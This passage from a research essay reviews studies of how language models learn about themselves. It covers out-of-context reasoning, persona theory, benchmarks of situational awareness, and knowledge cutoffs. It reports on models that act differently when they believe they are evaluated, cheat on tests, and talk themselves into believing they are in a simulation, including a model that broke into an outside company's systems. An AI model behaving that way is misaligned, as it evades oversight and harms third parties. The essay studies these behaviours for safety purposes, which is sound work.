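The supply view works only if reading about a fact is enough to change a model's behavior. Berglund and colleagues tested this with seven fictitious chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, but gave it no examples of these seven answering prompts. They then tested it on 100 questions per chatbot. Each prompt named the chatbot without mentioning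 its task, and the model had to answer without a chain of thought.

When the training set contained 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the described task at most 6% of the time. The rate was 2% before any fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Without paraphrases, adding examples of other chatbots at work did not help. The model evidently needed to see the fact in many different wordings, which is how facts about well-known AI systems appear on the internet.

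Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at acting it out. In a harder version, the prompt referred only to "Latent's AI assistant", and the model had to combine one document saying that Latent makes Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin speaks German. The best model succeeded 9% of the time. These are low scores from old models, but they show that a description alone can change behavior.

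Real training text also contradicts itself about AI systems, so a model has to learn which sources are reliable. The researchers attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news outlets and included evidence of how some of the chatbots actually behaved. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that outlet's description of new chatbots in 92% of cases. When both were right equally often, it repeated neither outlet's descriptions clearly more often. The experiment tested only the model's recall, not its behavior.

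In the last experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on nearly the same descriptions, except that one copy never read about Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and another 10 for being in German, although the prompts were in English and didn't mention German.

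| | Read that Pangolin speaks German | Did not read it |
|---|---|---|
| What it learned to do | Answer in German | Write more positive reviews |
| Final average reward | 9.16 | about 0.95 |

After 500 training steps, the copy that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time, while the other copy never discovered the bonus. Both had the same reward function and prompts, so the difference came from the documents, which moved q away from zero. But reward caused most of the increase after that, so someone who holds the incentive view can fairly cite the same result. Reward also strengthened the habit of answering in German more than the knowledge that Pangolin does so. By the end, the trained model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

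In these tests the model had to respond as Pangolin would, so it may have learned about a character and played it without taking the description to be about itself. An experiment by Hua and colleagues, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), comes closer to self-knowledge. The researchers trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a program is handling) to its Python code only during evaluation. The model then began to add type hints when the prompt stated that it was being evaluated, or gave it enough clues to infer this.

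### An Assistant with beliefs about itself

Marks and colleagues would probably not object to the idea that GPT-3 was only playing Pangolin, because they think chatbots always play a character. To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a model has to learn to simulate the people in them, including what those people want and believe. Post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, then "elicits and refines" one character, the Assistant. Users mostly talk to this character, which has beliefs about itself as well as a personality.

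Some of these beliefs seem to be left over from human characters. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A grader would be unlikely to reward that claim. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the many human characters in pretraining text.

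Training examples can also change the Assistant's beliefs about itself by accident. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states, although none of the training examples were about the date. Marks and colleagues reason that a character who used those names would be from the nineteenth century, so the training made the model more inclined to place the Assistant in that period.

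In a strict version of the theory, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, in which each example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a base model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the Assistant is a human rather than an AI, and that an AI is 20 times as likely as a human to begin a reply with "As a language model". One such reply changes the odds to 20 to 9 in favor of an AI, and a second changes them to 400 to 9. A correct bug fix is about equally likely from either, so a thousand bug fixes leave the odds where they were. Ordinary tasks would then tolerate self-knowledge because doing them well is no evidence about what the Assistant is.

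That may be too simple. If the model has to request files in a format that only software uses, the transcript is evidence that the Assistant is an AI, even if the grader only runs the tests. A model can therefore learn about itself from an ordinary task without being rewarded for the knowledge. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The Assistant character can't get all its self-knowledge from pretraining. According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. Pretraining text also mostly predates the finished model, so it contains very little about that model, though it may cover earlier chatbots at length. Developers have to add the missing details through training examples about the model's identity or through the prompt.

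It is also unclear how long the theory will hold. If post-training mainly draws out what a base model can already do, the Assistant's beliefs should come mostly from pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether it does. Language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire the skill from scratch. They expect more post-training to leave more room for behavior that no character explains. They had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

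### Work that may not need self-knowledge

Carlsmith doubted whether coding requires self-knowledge, and he thought that fixing security holes and some AI safety research might not strictly require it either. He pointed out that GPT-4 could already do many sophisticated tasks, so people who doubted that it was situationally aware had to allow that later models might do harder tasks without being aware.

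The reward gain G also supports this case for a simple bug fix, where neither the date nor the server matters. The argument is stronger for a model that writes one function than for an agent that works on a repository for hours and has to judge what its tools can do.

If useful work doesn't need self-knowledge, developers could try to leave it out. Carlsmith called this an important path to explore, although he didn't want to rely on it. One drastic proposal from readers of his analysis was to end the training text in the year 2000 and teach the model that it is human. Another was to train each record-breaking model in a censored simulation first, which would roughly double the cost of training. The reader who made the second proposal admitted that the censored model would lack modern knowledge and therefore most of its immediate economic value. Carlsmith shared Cotra's doubt that censorship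 would work, since more sophisticated models can more easily infer what is missing.

Methods for removing a subject from training text have improved since then. In August 2025, Anthropic described pretraining models from scratch on data without harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens reduces an unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents does, with less harm to the abilities developers want to keep. The method works better on larger models. For the largest, learning the unwanted subject took 7,000 times as much computing power.

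Self-knowledge would be harder to filter out of pretraining data than weapons chemistry. Weapons chemistry is a fairly narrow subject, while remarks about language models appear throughout code, news and ordinary conversation, and a coding model needs some of that material. Even if developers removed every mention of AI from pretraining, they would still tell the model a good deal about what it is by giving it a prompt with a list of tools and instructions for calling them.

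A milder proposal is to keep the facts about AIs in the training data but change the stories about them. *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI* warns against pretraining text full of hostile relations between AIs and humans, because models may draw on those characters, perhaps more so as they become more situationally aware. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that increasing the share of pretraining text about badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. A model that applies stories about AIs to its own conduct connects those AIs with the Assistant in some way, and it got the stories from documents.

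### Following the data or the reward

If self-knowledge is supplied and merely tolerated, it should depend on the data and not on the amount of reinforcement learning. Suppose two copies of a model have the same pretraining, examples and prompts, but one gets ten times as much reinforcement learning on coding and research. Under the incentive view, the copy with more reinforcement learning should make more use of whichever facts about itself raise its reward, while under the supply view the two should differ little, apart from drift.

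Suppose that both copies get the same reinforcement learning, but only one has read documents about its tools and its knowledge cutoff. The supply view predicts a gap from the start that later training does little to close. The incentive view predicts that the gap will narrow wherever the missing facts are useful and the less informed copy can discover them by trial and error. If a model has learned the wrong cutoff from its data, the supply view predicts that it will keep the error, while the incentive view predicts that training will correct it, or at least the resulting behavior, if the error lowers reward.

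Public checkpoints such as Olmo 3's let researchers look for these patterns at each stage of training. At least one result already counts against the supply view. OpenAI found that situationally aware reasoning increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, across diverse environments.

A defender of the supply view could reply that the models had already learned about tests and graders from text, and that training only made them mention the subject more often. But if they mention it more often because doing so raises reward, training rewards the use of self-knowledge, even if it didn't supply the facts. If training merely tolerates self-knowledge, the increase must come from something else that training rewards, such as longer chains of thought, or from drift. Drift should reduce these mentions in about as many training runs as it increases them.

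## The case that training rewards useful beliefs, whether or not they are true

Even if a model talks more about its situation because doing so raises reward, its statements may be false. In *RL creates split personas*, Jan Betley (2026) argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever belief leads to reward in a given context. A model could then hold one belief about its situation on hard coding tasks and a different one in ordinary conversation, and either could be false.

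The argument builds on the persona selection model, Anthropic's theory that post-training refines one character, the Assistant. Betley accepts the theory but thinks that enough reinforcement learning splits this character into several personas, and that the model learns to adopt whichever one is most likely to earn reward in each context. A persona includes beliefs, such as "I'm currently in a simulated environment", as well as values and habits.

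### How one model could learn two beliefs

The splitting starts with training tasks that reward departures from the Assistant's usual conduct, such as a coding task with tests that the model can cheat. According to Betley, success on such a task produces a general update, which makes the model more accepting of cheating everywhere, and a conditional update, which makes it more accepting of cheating in similar situations. Other tasks reward honest work, which weakens or cancels the general update. But they don't resemble the task where cheating worked, so part of the conditional update survives.

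As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's inclination to cheat is the sum of a general part and a part specific to each kind of task, all starting at 0. The flawed coding task adds 1 to the general part and 1 to the coding part. A chat task that penalizes dishonesty then subtracts 1 from the general part and 1 from the chat part. The general part is back at 0, but the model's total inclination is now +1 in coding and −1 in chat. A researcher who tested it only in chat would think training had made it more honest.

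Training could also reward a model for useful beliefs about itself, whether or not they are true. Betley sees nothing in reinforcement learning that pushes a model toward a consistent persona, except where consistency helps earn reward. A model that always acted on the most useful belief for the situation could score as well as one that had correct beliefs and acted on them optimally, and Betley suspects that the first approach is easier to learn.

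### The simulated internet

Betley's main example is a model that has to decide whether it is on the real internet. Suppose it trains on tasks where breaking into real systems is possible and earns reward, where legitimate solutions are harder, and where it never loses reward for attacking something real. Betley thinks the last condition probably holds for current models, because developers are unlikely to have built tasks that penalize attacks on the real internet.

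In the hypothetical example below, one task in 20 is connected to the real internet. Breaking in succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 10% for legitimate methods. The model breaks in only if it concludes that the internet is simulated.

| What the model concludes | Reward on simulated tasks | Reward on real tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "simulated" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| The truth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.575 |
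| Always "real" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Reaching the true conclusion lowers the model's reward by only 0.025 on average, but training compares attempts at the same task. On the tasks with real internet access, attempts that reach the false conclusion earn 0.5 more than the others. If half of the attempts reach it, the push toward it is q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This formula doesn't depend on whether a belief is true, and the result equals the push toward using a true belief about the knowledge cutoff in the earlier example of a changed software library.

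If training penalized attacks on real systems by more than 0.5, the model that reached the true conclusion would earn the most reward, however rare the real tasks were.

In this example, the reward gain G from knowing whether the internet is real is zero, because breaking in earns the most reward either way. A model that cared only about reward could ignore the question. But this model starts out unwilling to attack real systems, so the false belief that they are simulated raises its reward by making it willing to break in.

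Training could remove the obstacle more directly by teaching the model that attacking real systems is fine. Betley thinks this is harder to learn, because a well-behaved model almost never reasons that way and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does. Suppose that in one attempt in a million the model openly decides to do harm, while in one in a hundred it concludes that it is in a simulation. If both are equally successful, training pushes the model toward the simulation belief nearly 10,000 times as strongly.

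Betley expects the resulting model to give reasonable answers when simply asked whether an environment looks real, but to conclude that it is in a simulation when a task would require harmful actions on the real internet.

### A real case of mistaken simulation

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in which a prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model noticed signs that the internet was real, reasoned its way back to believing it was simulated, and gained unauthorized access to an outside company's systems. In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the model's false belief was arguably reasonable.

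In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged that the model's reasoning had been biased. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies labeled 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1% that way. This resembles the split that Betley predicts. However, the model in the incident had also read a prompt denying that it had internet access and a long record of its own earlier reasoning. Either could have caused the difference, even if reward played no part.

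It is also unclear how much the belief affected what the model did. Researchers reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model would have acted the same way whatever it concluded, the conclusion earned it no reward. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan.

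The belief clearly affected the behavior of an unreleased research model in a separate incident. The model backed off in every rerun where researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the systems were real, and in none where they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated.

The evidence from training is less favorable to Betley. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation. The websites and applications in those episodes really were simulated, so the model was right about being in a simulation. If training had steadily rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common, but it became less common. Milder biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, did not become more common over training in any of the five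 models Anthropic checked.

As another explanation, Anthropic suggests that models may lean toward concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many training environments are simulations. If no training task were connected to the real internet, the reward would be the same in the first two rows of the table, and training would not teach the model to tell the two situations apart. The model would have learned that its training environments were simulated and wrongly applied that belief to a real one.

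In Anthropic's first report, the research model stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real, and Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. Betley guessed that the model had simply had less reinforcement learning so far, and that more of it on exploitable tasks would teach this model too to "realize" that it was in a simulation.

Later evidence is mixed. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. But two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the least biased reasoning of the models tested. Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

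This does not refute Betley's prediction, which was about exploitable tasks. Anthropic had been removing such tasks and adding others that reward a model for accepting that it cannot reach its goal legitimately. In one comparison, researchers started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, which had an average score of about 5.2. Training it with more of the added tasks lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. Developers can apparently use reward to make a model's reasoning about its situation more honest if they choose tasks for that purpose. Because such tasks are chosen to teach honesty, the result is only weak evidence about what ordinary tasks reward.

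### When useful beliefs are also true

Betley agrees with the incentive view, against the supply view, that reward acts on a model's beliefs about itself, but doesn't expect reward to make those beliefs more accurate in general.

Useful beliefs tend to be true when mistakes lower the model's score. An agent that believes it has a search tool when it doesn't will waste a turn trying to use it, and an assistant with the wrong date will book the wrong Friday. For facts like these, Betley's argument and the incentive view lead to much the same predictions.

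Rewarding useful beliefs differs from rewarding true ones when mistakes carry no penalty and the belief changes what the model is willing to do or how long it keeps trying. Suppose a grader gives 0 for both giving up and failing, and extra effort isn't penalized. An agent that wrongly believes it can solve every task will then score at least as well as one that knows its limits, and better if the second agent sometimes gives up too early.

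Reward can also strengthen a bad inference from a true belief. Betley quotes Claude Opus 5's reasoning in a test where it ran a simulated business: "It's a collusive arrangement, but allowed in this simulation". The model was right that it was in a simulation. If this reasoning earned reward, training would strengthen the inference from "this is simulated" to "this is allowed", which could cause harm if the model later mistook a real situation for a simulation.

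Training a model that starts with a false but reward-raising belief about itself would help distinguish the three views. The supply view predicts that the belief will stay roughly the same, and the incentive view gives no reason to expect training to correct it, because the error doesn't lower reward. Betley's argument predicts that the belief will grow stronger, mainly in contexts where it raises reward. The model's answer to the same question about itself should then depend on what it is doing when asked.

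### Is talk about graders an excuse?

Betley concedes that split personas don't really explain why models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning progresses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model increasingly followed what it believed its grader preferred, which suggests a rival explanation. As Betley reads it, this explanation assumes a single persona that works out what the grader prefers in each environment and acts on it.

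Betley doubts that this explanation covers every learned habit. Suppose developers train a model to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". If the explanation held here, the model would believe that a grader exists who likes one-token answers to such prompts. Betley thinks the model would learn the habit without imagining such a grader.

Betley offers a guess about why the talk increases and gives it about a 30% chance of explaining what researchers have observed. When a model has learned to misbehave in some contexts, its chain of thought still has to get from its usual principles to the bad action. "The grader would want me to do this" can justify almost anything. It may also be easier for a well-behaved model to write than "I want to do this" or "this is right", because its developers have told it a lot about what it should value but nothing about what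 the grader prefers.

There is some evidence that training can produce excuses of this general kind. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave a small model written principles that conflicted with its reinforcement learning. The more training the model had received, the more it twisted those principles in its reasoning to support the trained behavior.

Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the grader experiment, replied in the comments on *RL creates split personas*. Schoen also studies metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described, and includes most talk about graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) treats metagaming as a problem for interpreting how models behave.

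Schoen agreed that excuses are part of the explanation. Models occasionally claim that a grader rewards breaking an explicit rule, even when the claim makes no sense and they have already worked out correctly how the task will be graded. But Schoen pointed out that models also reason about graders when they have no misbehavior to justify. By the end of training, at least, this reasoning seems to raise reward even on harmless work, so training may strengthen it largely because it is useful.

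Anthropic's tests on a version of Claude Mythos 5 support Schoen. On coding tasks where the model could exploit another model's judgment of its work, researchers suppressed internal activity associated with being graded, and the model's reward for its behavior fell. Mainly, the model presented its work differently. For example, it flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls and less often said that it had followed instructions. These habits don't seem to excuse any wrongdoing. The model also rarely mentioned the grader in its reasoning, so the result is better evidence about unspoken awareness than about the talk that Betley was trying to explain.

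The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | If talk about graders is an excuse | If it is useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Mostly before actions the model would otherwise avoid | Wherever it is unclear what will score well |
| What the model claims the grader wants | Whatever fits the planned action | Increasingly, what the grader actually rewards |
| Effect of suppressing it | Less misbehavior, little change on harmless tasks | Lower reward on harmless tasks too |

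The increase OpenAI observed in its models also appeared in capability tests and games, which fits the right-hand column, although a model can cheat at those too. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader exists or what it rewards, but note that further training typically reduces such errors. The senseless claims Schoen has seen are better explained as excuses. A model could also learn to think about graders because it helps, then learn to use the same reasoning to justify nearly anything.

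Betley is quite confident that the split-persona account makes sense, but calls it "far from being proven" and presents no new experiments. Betley doesn't know whether it is better than the grader-based explanation, and thinks both may be right about different kinds of misbehavior. Schoen found it hard to say what the persona selection model would have predicted in advance about models that try to please their graders.

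A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same exploitable tasks, some of which contain convincing evidence that the systems are real. Researchers would penalize only one copy for attacking those systems. They could then ask both copies whether a new environment is real, first directly and then in the middle of a task. If Betley is right, the copies should give similar answers when asked directly but different answers during the task.

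## Knowing that one is an AI, which one, and when one's knowledge ends

Researchers can check a model's name, its maker and the month its training data end, so these facts are a good test of the three views. If the supply view is right, ordinary tasks should leave a model's mistakes about itself unchanged. If the incentive view is right, they should correct mistakes that reduce reward, and if Betley is right, they should strengthen mistakes that earn reward.

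### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a set of more than 12,000 questions that test what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists seven task categories. Most of the descriptions below follow *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, an interview with a co-creator of the dataset.

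| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about itself, such as when its developer released it |
| Influence | Judge what a language model can and cannot directly affect |
| Introspection | Report on its own processing, such as how many tokens a string of rare words takes up |
| Stages | Say whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |
| Self-recognition | Tell its own writing from someone else's |
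| Identity leverage | Follow the instruction for AIs when the prompt gives humans a different one |
| Anti-imitation | Produce output that imitating its training text would not give, such as choosing between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30% |

Identity leverage is probably the best test of self-locating knowledge here, because the model has to use the fact that it is an AI, rather than just state it, to decide, for example, whether to answer in German or English. Evans said that this is surprisingly difficult for many models.

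Laine and colleagues also ran the questions with a short reminder in the prompt that the model is a large language model. According to Evans, giving models facts about themselves in the prompt raised their scores. The reminder reveals part of the answer to some questions, but it contains no information about tasks such as counting tokens, so any improvement on those must come from knowledge the model already had but wasn't applying. A reminder in the prompt can therefore produce some of the improvement that would otherwise require training.

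At the time of the interview, the best model was Claude 3.5, which scored 54 on the full benchmark. Evans put the highest realistic score at about 90 and expected models to reach it in roughly three years. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists later scores on SAD-mini, a subset of 2,904 multiple-choice questions from five of the tasks: 67% for Claude 3 Opus (March 2024), 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (July 2025) and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). These models are old now. The subset omits harder tasks, so its scores are not comparable with Evans's 54 and 90.

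Scores also vary widely between tasks, which the overall score doesn't show. Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a UK government version of the test, reports results for Claude 3 Opus with the reminder in its prompt. The model got 95% on questions where the natural human answer is wrong for an AI. It got 47% on identifying whether a text came from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment, where guessing would give 25%. On separating tests from real use, it got 52%, about the same as guessing.

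SAD scores give little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects situational awareness. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 75% on SAD-mini, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek R1, which was also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, scored only 56%. o1-preview also writes a chain of thought before it answers, which Evans expected to help on this test regardless of what a model had learned about itself.

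Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that SAD scores also correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. They question whether SAD measures situational awareness in particular. If better general knowledge and reasoning raise SAD scores, the scores could have improved every year without any training that rewarded self-knowledge. Uuk and colleagues also warn that a model may have memorized a correct answer about itself. They conclude from six studies of models up to mid-2025 that situational awareness was "weakly implausible", but scoring the studies less strictly could reverse that conclusion.

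### What a gap between base and chat models can show

Evans said that base models generally do much worse on SAD than models with chat training. This gap does not by itself show that chat training rewards self-knowledge, because chat training includes examples that state the model's identity, practice at answering questions in the expected format, preference training, and any reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Evans's own explanation was closer to teaching than to reward, since he said that companies are "already implicitly trying" to make models situationally aware at this stage.

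The gap is also less regular than Evans's summary suggests. TakeOverBench has SAD-mini scores for three base models in the Llama 2 family and their chat versions:

| Llama 2 model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 47% | 39% | −8 |
| 13 billion weights | 42% | 49% | +7 |
| 70 billion weights | 50% | 51% | +1 |

The average change is zero. The full benchmark may show a clearer gap because it includes tasks where the model writes its own answer, and a base model can easily answer those as a human would.

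Even there, one base model did better than its testers expected. When they asked the base version of GPT-4 to describe itself and its situation, in prompts that didn't mention AI, 15 of its 20 answers discussed AI. Some said that the writer was a neural network, though most were incoherent. Evans guessed that the model had no deep knowledge of itself, and that the questions resembled those people ask AIs. Its training data ended in 2021, when little such text existed, so a small number of documents seems to have been enough to produce these answers.

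Evans suggested fine-tuning a base model on a very small set of examples about its situation and measuring how far its score rises. If a few hundred examples closed most of the gap, little of it would be left to attribute to reward. Researchers could then train both the fine-tuned model and the original base model with reinforcement learning on coding, and see whether either model's score rises further.

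### How developers teach a model its name

Open training recipes use few examples to teach a model its identity. Developers often call these examples "hard-coded", which *Nile-Chat* (2025) defines as prompts about the model's identity or its creators. Its training mix includes 14 such examples, each repeated ten times.

According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wrote 24 hard-coded prompts about identity for its Tülu 3 models and repeated them to make 240 fine-tuning examples, or roughly one in 4,000 of the full set of about 940,000. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a data table in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 69 hard-coded examples among about 2.1 million for fine-tuning, or one in 30,000, and none for preference training. But Ettinger and colleagues started that fine-tuning from the reasoning model's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had already been trained on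 290 examples about its identity.

Developers would probably need such examples even if ordinary tasks did reward a model for knowing its name. The name "Olmo 3" hardly appears in text from before the model existed, so a base model would almost never give it as its own name, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does. In terms of the persona selection model, the network learns from the examples who the Assistant is.

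### Models that name the wrong maker

A model can learn to name its maker from a few examples without learning that the answer is specific to itself. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Tülu 3 sometimes claims that its maker, Ai2, also made other companies' models, including Claude, and traces this to 220 identity prompts in the training data. Tülu 3's base model was trained on text up to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so it had probably seen the correct answer. Tülu 3 seems to have learned to answer "Ai2" whenever someone asks who made an AI. This rule gives the correct answer when the question is about Tülu 3, even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being asked about itself.

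StepFun's model Step3 made the opposite mistake. In tests described in *Just Ask* (2026), it named three different developers depending on how the testers asked, and only one way of asking led it to name StepFun. The paper suggests that StepFun had fine-tuned the model on text from DeepSeek's models and some from GPT-4. If so, Step3 learned to say what those models say about themselves.

Both errors follow the training data, as the supply view predicts. The rest of training evidently did not penalize them often enough to remove them, as we would expect if it consists mainly of ordinary tasks. When a model fixes a bug, its code passes the hidden tests no matter which company the model thinks is its developer. A human rater might well mark down a wrong name, but only if the conversation turned to who built the model. The view that reward strengthens useful beliefs also predicts no change, because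 a wrong name does not affect the score on ordinary tasks.

An AI agent that promises to deliver a package in person fails the task, and a grader that checks whether the package arrived will catch the failure. But the agent could avoid this mistake just by keeping to the tools in its prompt, without thinking about whether it is an AI.

### Two ideas of the current year

Dates show more clearly how a model acquires a fact about its situation. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model can have two largely separate ideas of what year it is.

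To find a model's implicit current year, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The implicit current year was the first one for which the past tense was less likely. Across 13 base models, this year was on average only 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. In the smaller OLMo 2 model they studied, which has one billion weights, it was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after the second, which used newer data.

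They also asked for the current year in ten different wordings. At the end of pretraining, the same model's answers varied widely, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time, and the average probability it gave its answer rose from 6% to 60%. OLMo 2's later training stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, changed the answer little.

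To see what fine-tuning contributed, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated it with altered data. When they shifted all the years in the data by a fixed amount, the model's answer moved by the same amount. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model gave a year for nine of the ten wordings, always 2021. The remaining examples contained no years, so they could not have taught the model the date. They taught it to follow instructions, which was enough to turn scattered guesses into one consistent answer, only two years off. A comparison of base and chat models would show this as a gain in self-knowledge, although nobody had taught the model the date or rewarded it for knowing it.

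The year a model gives when asked and the year its verb tenses imply also respond differently to prompts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 different years in a system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. A model whose fine-tuning data included a line stating the year gave the prompt's year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest models they tested, always gave the prompt's year, and its verb tenses matched it about half the time.

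Pretraining rewards a model for inferring the year a document was written, because the year helps it predict the next verb. But a model could use that year perfectly without any idea that its own knowledge stops there, or that someone might be using the model two years later.

### The cutoff a model states

Developers often put these dates in the prompt. The standard prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and then the current date, and OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models has a line for each. Some developers also include news from after the model's cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app named the US president inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024.

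Without such help, models can be badly wrong about when their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date after which their accuracy dropped. It compared that date with the developer's published cutoff and the one the model stated.

| Model | Cutoff the model states | Cutoff the developer states | Accuracy drops |
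|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | Mid-2024 | September 2023 |

The error in gpt-oss-120b may come from its training text. September 2021 was the cutoff of the original GPT-4, and many web pages repeat that date in connection with ChatGPT. Both models in the table had extensive reinforcement learning, which evidently did not correct them. The supply view predicts this for a model that has learned the wrong cutoff. The incentive view is consistent with it only if the error had little or no effect on the models' reward. That is plausible, since a model that always sees its cutoff in the prompt during training loses no reward by storing the wrong one.

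The cutoff date given in a prompt can also change a model's answer. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. By default, the model behaved as though its knowledge ended in October and said it knew of no such meeting. When the system prompt put the cutoff in November, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. If it did know, it had failed to give the date by default because of its belief about its cutoff.

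### What models know and what they say they know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this more systematically. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Models first had to pick the correct value from a short list. In a separate question, they chose a value paired with a statement that they knew it or were guessing. Qian and colleagues measured knowledge on 1,340 facts, correcting for easy strategies such as repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would score about 27%.

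| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then picked the exact figure, $55.51. Qian and colleagues interpret such cases as hidden knowledge, but some may be reasonable modesty. A person who leans toward one of four prices without being sure could honestly say "I don't know" and still pick the right one more than half the time.

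Llama-3.3-70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know the answers until early 2023, closer to its official cutoff of December 2023. GPT-5's accuracy and claims of knowledge both dropped off in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its official cutoff.

The experiment also suggests that a grader that scored only the value would give a model no reason to describe its knowledge correctly. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was answering on a date before the outcome, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Such a grader would therefore have rewarded both sets of answers almost equally. To encourage correct descriptions, reward would have to depend on the claim itself, or on a decision that follows from it.

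### An internal signal of outdated facts

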